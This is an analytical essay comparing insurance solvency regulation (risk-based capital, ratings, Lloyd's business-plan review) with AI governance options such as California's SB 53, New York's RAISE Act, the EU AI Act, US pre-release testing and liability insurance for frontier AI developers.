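Until the early 1990s, US states required insurers to hold only a flat minimum of capital, averaging about $2 million, according to Harrington's *Capital Adequacy in Insurance and Reinsurance* (2005). A 1990 congressional report, which Harrington describes elsewhere, blamed several large failures of the 1980s on bad management, fraud and ineffective state regulation. State regulators then developed risk-based capital rules. An insurer's required capital now rises with its unpaid claims, its premiums, the risk of its investments and unusually fast growth.

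Taiwan made a similar change in 2003. It had required every insurer to hold the same minimum capital, but now it requires each to hold at least twice a figure calculated from that insurer's risks. An insurer with capital of 240 and a risk figure of 100 has a ratio of 240%. If it takes on risky business that raises the figure to 130, its ratio falls to 185%, below the required 200%, and it must raise capital or give up some of the business.

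*Risk-based Capital Regime Adoption and Underwriting Performance* (Chen, Chang and Shiu, 2021) reports that Taiwan's average loss ratio fell from 67% in 1995–2002 to 51% in 2003–2016. It fell at all 15 insurers with figures for both periods. The later period included several years after Taiwan deregulated insurance prices, which should have pushed loss ratios up. But the new capital rules applied to every insurer, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

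They also found that insurers with high loss ratios improved, while those with low ratios got worse. They had predicted this because careful insurers would have spare capital under the new rules and could use it to sell riskier policies. A minimum standard may therefore lead the most careful firms to take more risk, even as it makes the least careful firms safer.

The American capital rules constrained few insurers. In 1999, the median property and liability insurer had more than three times the capital at which the rules first required action. Reliance, which had sold policies at low prices in the soft market of the 1990s, failed while the rules were in force. Its debts exceeded its assets by an estimated $1.1 billion.

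*Insolvency Experience, Risk-Based Capital, and Prompt Corrective Action in Property-Liability Insurance* (Cummins, Harrington and Klein, 1995) found that the reserve component of the risk-based capital formula had almost no power to predict which insurers would fail, although it accounted for half of the industry's required capital. One likely reason is that an insurer that underestimates its claims also reports smaller reserves, which lowers its capital requirement. AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because a developer's own estimate of a model's abilities determines which safeguards the developer must use.

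Regulators therefore need to check the estimates too. The Australian insurer HIH collapsed in 2001 with a shortfall of up to A$5.3 billion. A royal commission blamed the collapse mainly on HIH's failure to set aside enough money for claims, and found that the regulator had missed warning signs. Australia afterwards required insurers to take an actuary's advice and hold reserves with at least a 75% chance of covering their claims.

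Regulatory pressure works least well on the firms that need it most. *The Relationship Between Regulatory Pressure and Insurer Risk Taking* (Lin, Lai and Powers, 2014) found that insurers with little capital seemed to know that regulators might soon intervene but did not fully respond. *Adverse Impacts of Regulatory Reforms and Policy Remedies* (Jia, Wu and Zhao, 2020) presents a model in which stricter rules can even make the weakest firms take more risk.

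### Ratings and business plans

A bad rating costs an insurer money only if customers care about it, as business customers tend to do. In *Market Discipline in Property/Casualty Insurance*, Epermanis and Harrington (2006) found that premium losses after a downgrade were especially large for insurers that fell below A−, the lowest grade many businesses accept. They found no sign that downgraded insurers then grew rapidly, which is further evidence against the idea that weakened insurers usually gamble.

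Rating agencies can also act faster than regulators. After the hurricanes of 2005, AM Best tightened its standards for catastrophe risk within a year, while US regulators did not add a catastrophe charge to their capital formula until 2017. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) compares how insurers responded. Those that sold to businesses reduced their exposure in dangerous areas, and the ones under the most pressure in 2006 also had lower loss ratios in 2010–2022. Insurers of homes and private cars accepted lower ratings and increased their exposure.

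Basten and Kartasheva attribute the contrast to customers. A one-notch downgrade was associated with at least 6% lower premium growth for business insurers but had no clear effect on the others. Business insurers also started out financially stronger, so the stricter ratings may not explain the whole difference.

The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI developers work like the ratings of home insurers, since customers have little reason to pay for protection against catastrophes. A government could make the grades matter more by refusing to buy from developers below a certain grade.

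Lloyd's has more power than a rating agency because syndicates need its approval for their business plans. In 2017 the market's combined ratio reached 114%, and Lloyd's then told syndicates to fix or drop the worst-performing tenth of their business. The ratio fell to 104.5% in 2018 and 102.1% in 2019, but hurricanes had made 2017 unusually expensive and insurance prices were beginning to rise anyway.

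This kind of review can reduce the pressure to match a bad price, because a syndicate that turns down a customer knows that Lloyd's is restraining the other syndicates too. But the customer can still go to an insurer outside Lloyd's, just as an AI customer could go to a foreign developer.

### The case against curbing the cycle

Feldblum argues in *Underwriting Cycles and Insurance Solvency* that attempts to curb the cycle often do more harm than good. Price controls can make insurance harder to buy, and regulators would have to check discounts policy by policy to control liability prices properly. Feldblum also argues that insurer failures help end soft markets, because the remaining insurers can return to adequate prices once aggressive rivals are gone.

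Insurance customers at least get cheap cover in a soft market, and careful insurers survive to replace the reckless ones. Neither may be true of an AI disaster, so Feldblum's argument is much weaker for extreme AI risks than for insurance.

Harrington objects that regulators make mistakes, and this applies to AI as well. Suppose 10 of 100 firms are reckless, and a rule restricts 8 of them but also 9 of the 90 sound firms. More than half of the 17 restricted firms are then sound. Harrington concludes that rules should be milder where customers already make firms careful, and that accuracy matters more where they do not.

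For AI, this argument supports strict rules against dangers that customers cannot judge, but only if regulators can assess models well. AI regulators have one advantage over insurance regulators, since there are so few frontier developers that they could examine each one closely.

### What do the AI laws require?

The main rules differ in whether they set a minimum standard or only hold developers to policies they wrote themselves.

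| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Minimum safety standard? | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, developers must follow their own frameworks | Mainly large developers, in principle including foreign ones |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | No, similar to California's law | Similar to California's law |
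| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Partly, developers must assess and reduce serious risks | Any developer that offers a powerful model in the EU |
| US pre-release testing | Operating, but with unpublished rules | Unknown | Mainly US developers |

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. The law was already in force and did not prevent the change.

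The law is more useful against quiet departures from a written policy. It requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Holding companies to their own policies also gives them a reason to write vague ones. OpenAI, for example, defended its GPT-5.3-Codex launch by saying that its framework was ambiguous.

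New York came closer to setting a minimum standard. Its legislature first passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The final law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The federal government could still try to override such state laws, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that President Trump's AI order of June 2026 did not address this.

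The EU law has larger penalties and reaches foreign companies. Developers can comply by following its code of practice, which requires them to write a framework defining which risks are acceptable and submit it, along with any changes, to the EU's AI Office. They can still rewrite the framework, but the European Commission can demand better safeguards, restrict a model or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the law.

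These laws cover models based on the amount of computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press points out that developers can stay below a threshold or make a model more capable with a little extra training. It recommends combining thresholds with tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and regular updates to the criteria.

### Is US testing a form of licensing?

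OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. That month, a draft presidential order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The White House canceled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning to pass on worries that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

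The June 2 order shortened the period to at most 30 days. It kept the arrangement voluntary and said it did not authorize a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action against Fable as a ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1.

OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration later approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the program is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) describes it the same way in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, but he also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent.

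The administration reportedly completed its rules in August but did not publish them. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about them. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what happens to a model that fails.

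If all the leading developers had to wait the same 30 days, none would fall behind another by waiting. That would address the competitive pressure to loosen safety standards, which California's law does not. But the National Security Agency chooses which models the review covers by testing their hacking abilities, so the review could miss a model that is dangerous in another way.

Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a voluntary system cannot bind an unwilling developer. Just Security also published the view that mandatory licensing would need existing legal authority or a new law from Congress. The export controls show how much pressure the government can apply without a new law.

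The same power could let officials favor some companies over others. The James Madison Institute and the Center for American Progress both worry about this, although they have very different politics. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on models, but with public disclosure and court review. Reviews also take time, and a critic quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein points to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models.

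Foreign competitors are harder to restrain. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could help Chinese developers. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. After that, export controls can help only at certain points. Even within the United States, Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to Thorlin's *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026).

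### May developers agree to slow down?

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have both been open to a pause if every competitor joined. But an agreement between rivals to delay their products could violate competition law, because it limits what customers can buy.

Competitors who defend an agreement on safety grounds might lose in court. In 1978, an association of American engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The court rejected the argument, ruling that competition law does not allow firms to defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers can share testing methods or warnings about attacks with less legal risk, as long as each decides for itself when to release a model. They can also lobby together for a law.

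US insurers are partly exempt from federal competition law where states regulate them. Feldblum notes that California's attorney general thought this exemption protected joint pricing. AI developers have no equivalent exemption, and the White House's support for their voluntary safety standards does not create one.

Harrington observes that when a government requires insurers to guarantee one another's policies, they avoid the competition-law problems of a private scheme. Likewise, Congress could require a waiting period that developers might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.

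### The case for insurance as regulation

Once a liability insurer has collected a premium, it saves money by preventing accidents. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this can make insurers better safety regulators than the government. Product liability insurers examine designs and quality controls, and car insurers have often given a 20% discount for a device that helps recover stolen cars. There is also some evidence that workplaces became safer when employers' premiums depended on their accident records.

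An AI insurer could require outside tests, charge developers less if they have better safeguards, and raise premiums after near misses. Its own estimate of the risk, made with its own money at stake, could correct an overoptimistic developer. Insurance would also give safety staff a financial argument for delaying a release.

But insurers try to prevent only the losses they expect to pay. Suppose an insurer covered the first $10 billion of harm in the earlier example, where a $20 billion safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $10 trillion accident. Its expected payment would be $100 million. It would have reason to demand a $20 million test that halved the risk, because that would save it $50 million. It would have no reason to pay for the $20 billion safeguard, which would save it only $100 million.

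Existing cover appears to be far smaller than that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the amount was much lower.

Many insurers would rather exclude AI risks than monitor them. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that uses this exclusion no longer pays for such harm, so it has no reason to inspect the customer's safeguards. Specialist policies also appeared in 2025, including one from Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers, that covers businesses whose AI tools perform badly. Such policies could improve ordinary reliability but offer little protection against a catastrophe.

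### Who would keep the insurers strict?

Insurers may also lower their safety requirements to win AI developers' business. Suppose a strict insurer charges $100 million and requires a month of extra testing, which costs the developer another $100 million in lost sales. A rival insurer that expects $150 million in claims without the testing could charge $160 million, make a profit and save the developer $40 million. In a soft market, the rival might charge only $120 million, which would raise the developer's saving to $80 million.

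AI insurance would be prone to underpricing for many of the same reasons as other liability insurance, and insurers would have few past losses to learn from. A developer could also choose whichever insurer had the most optimistic view of its models. Insurers know that they can become less disciplined. In Carrier Management (2026), Jim Williamson of Everest wondered whether property prices would keep falling "as the greed overcomes the fear factor".

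After ransomware claims rose around 2020, cyber insurers raised prices steeply, and many refused customers without basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Insurers had known about these protections for years but insisted on them widely only after heavy losses. Prices were falling again by 2023, so customers with weak security have had more insurers to choose from.

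If a government made insurance compulsory, it would also have to set minimum inspection terms and check the insurers' reserves. Otherwise, an AI developer could meet the requirement with a policy from the least demanding insurer.

A mutual insurer owned by the developers might be stricter, since each member would help pay for the others' accidents. American nuclear plant operators have a similar arrangement, in which all must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. But AI companies might refuse to show their models to an inspector who worked for their competitors, and a few developers could not cover a very large disaster.

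### Which option fits which cause?

Each measure works best against a different reason for loosening standards.

| Measure | Cause it addresses best | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory capital or liability insurance | Owners do not bear the full loss | Cannot cover an extreme disaster |
| Outside checks of tests and forecasts | Developers are too optimistic | Needs skilled inspectors with deep access |
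| Legally binding safety frameworks | Managers quietly depart from a written policy | Developers can rewrite the policy |
| A common minimum standard | Careful developers match careless ones | A badly designed rule binds everyone |
| The same waiting period for every release | Developers rush to be first | Delays useful products too |
| Minimum safety ratings for government suppliers | Customers ignore hidden dangers | A developer can give up government business |

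A common minimum standard best addresses the fear that careful developers will lower their standards to match a careless one. It could start with a few requirements that are easy to check, such as a fixed period for outside testing and working protection against theft of the model. A liability insurer could add its own checks, but a developer would have to meet the minimum whichever insurer it chose.

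The effect on foreign competition would depend on what developers had to delay. Suppose US developers are six months ahead of a foreign rival that ignores the rules. A 30-day wait before each release would shorten their lead in reaching customers by one month, and the loss would not grow as long as research continued during the wait.

Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one is different because the delays could add up. If two such models appeared each year, the waits would total four to six months. Developers would lose less time than that because they could keep working with older models, but the lead could still disappear within a few years unless the foreign rival also waited.
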